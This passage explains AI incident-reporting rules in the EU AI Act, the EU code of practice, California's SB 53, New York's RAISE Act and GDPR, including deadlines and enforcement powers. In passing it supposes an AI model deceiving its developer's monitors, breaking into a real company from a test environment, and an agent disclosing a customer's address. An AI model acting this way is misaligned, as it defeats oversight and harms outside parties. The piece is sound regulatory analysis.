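The act also has a route that does not require harm. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must explain its reasons, but the law sets no minimum number of incidents, so one well-documented test result could be enough. The Commission can then ask the developer for documents and information. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code.

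If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model or order it withdrawn from the market. The developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It adds deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category could cover a model's break-in at a real company during an evaluation, even if the evaluator never meant the model to leave the test environment.

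Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law covers involve actual harm, such as injury after a developer loses control of a model.

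A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's own controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception makes sense because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests, but people could disagree about what a test was designed to provoke. If a model deceived its developer's monitors during an ordinary coding test, the exception probably would not apply.

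| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Does a test result count if nobody is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Without undue delay | No, though it could support an alert from the scientific panel |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Possibly, if the test led to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes, for some deception outside a test designed to provoke it |

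New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The laws also differ in what happens after a report. The Commission can investigate the model further, much as NHTSA investigated Waymo's fleet. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no procedure for ordering more tests or a search of old records, so a developer could report one incident on time and never look for others.

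The company in the running example would not have to report its agent's disclosure under any of these rules, since the customer existed only in a test database. If the agent gave out a real customer's address in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation would apply. It requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.
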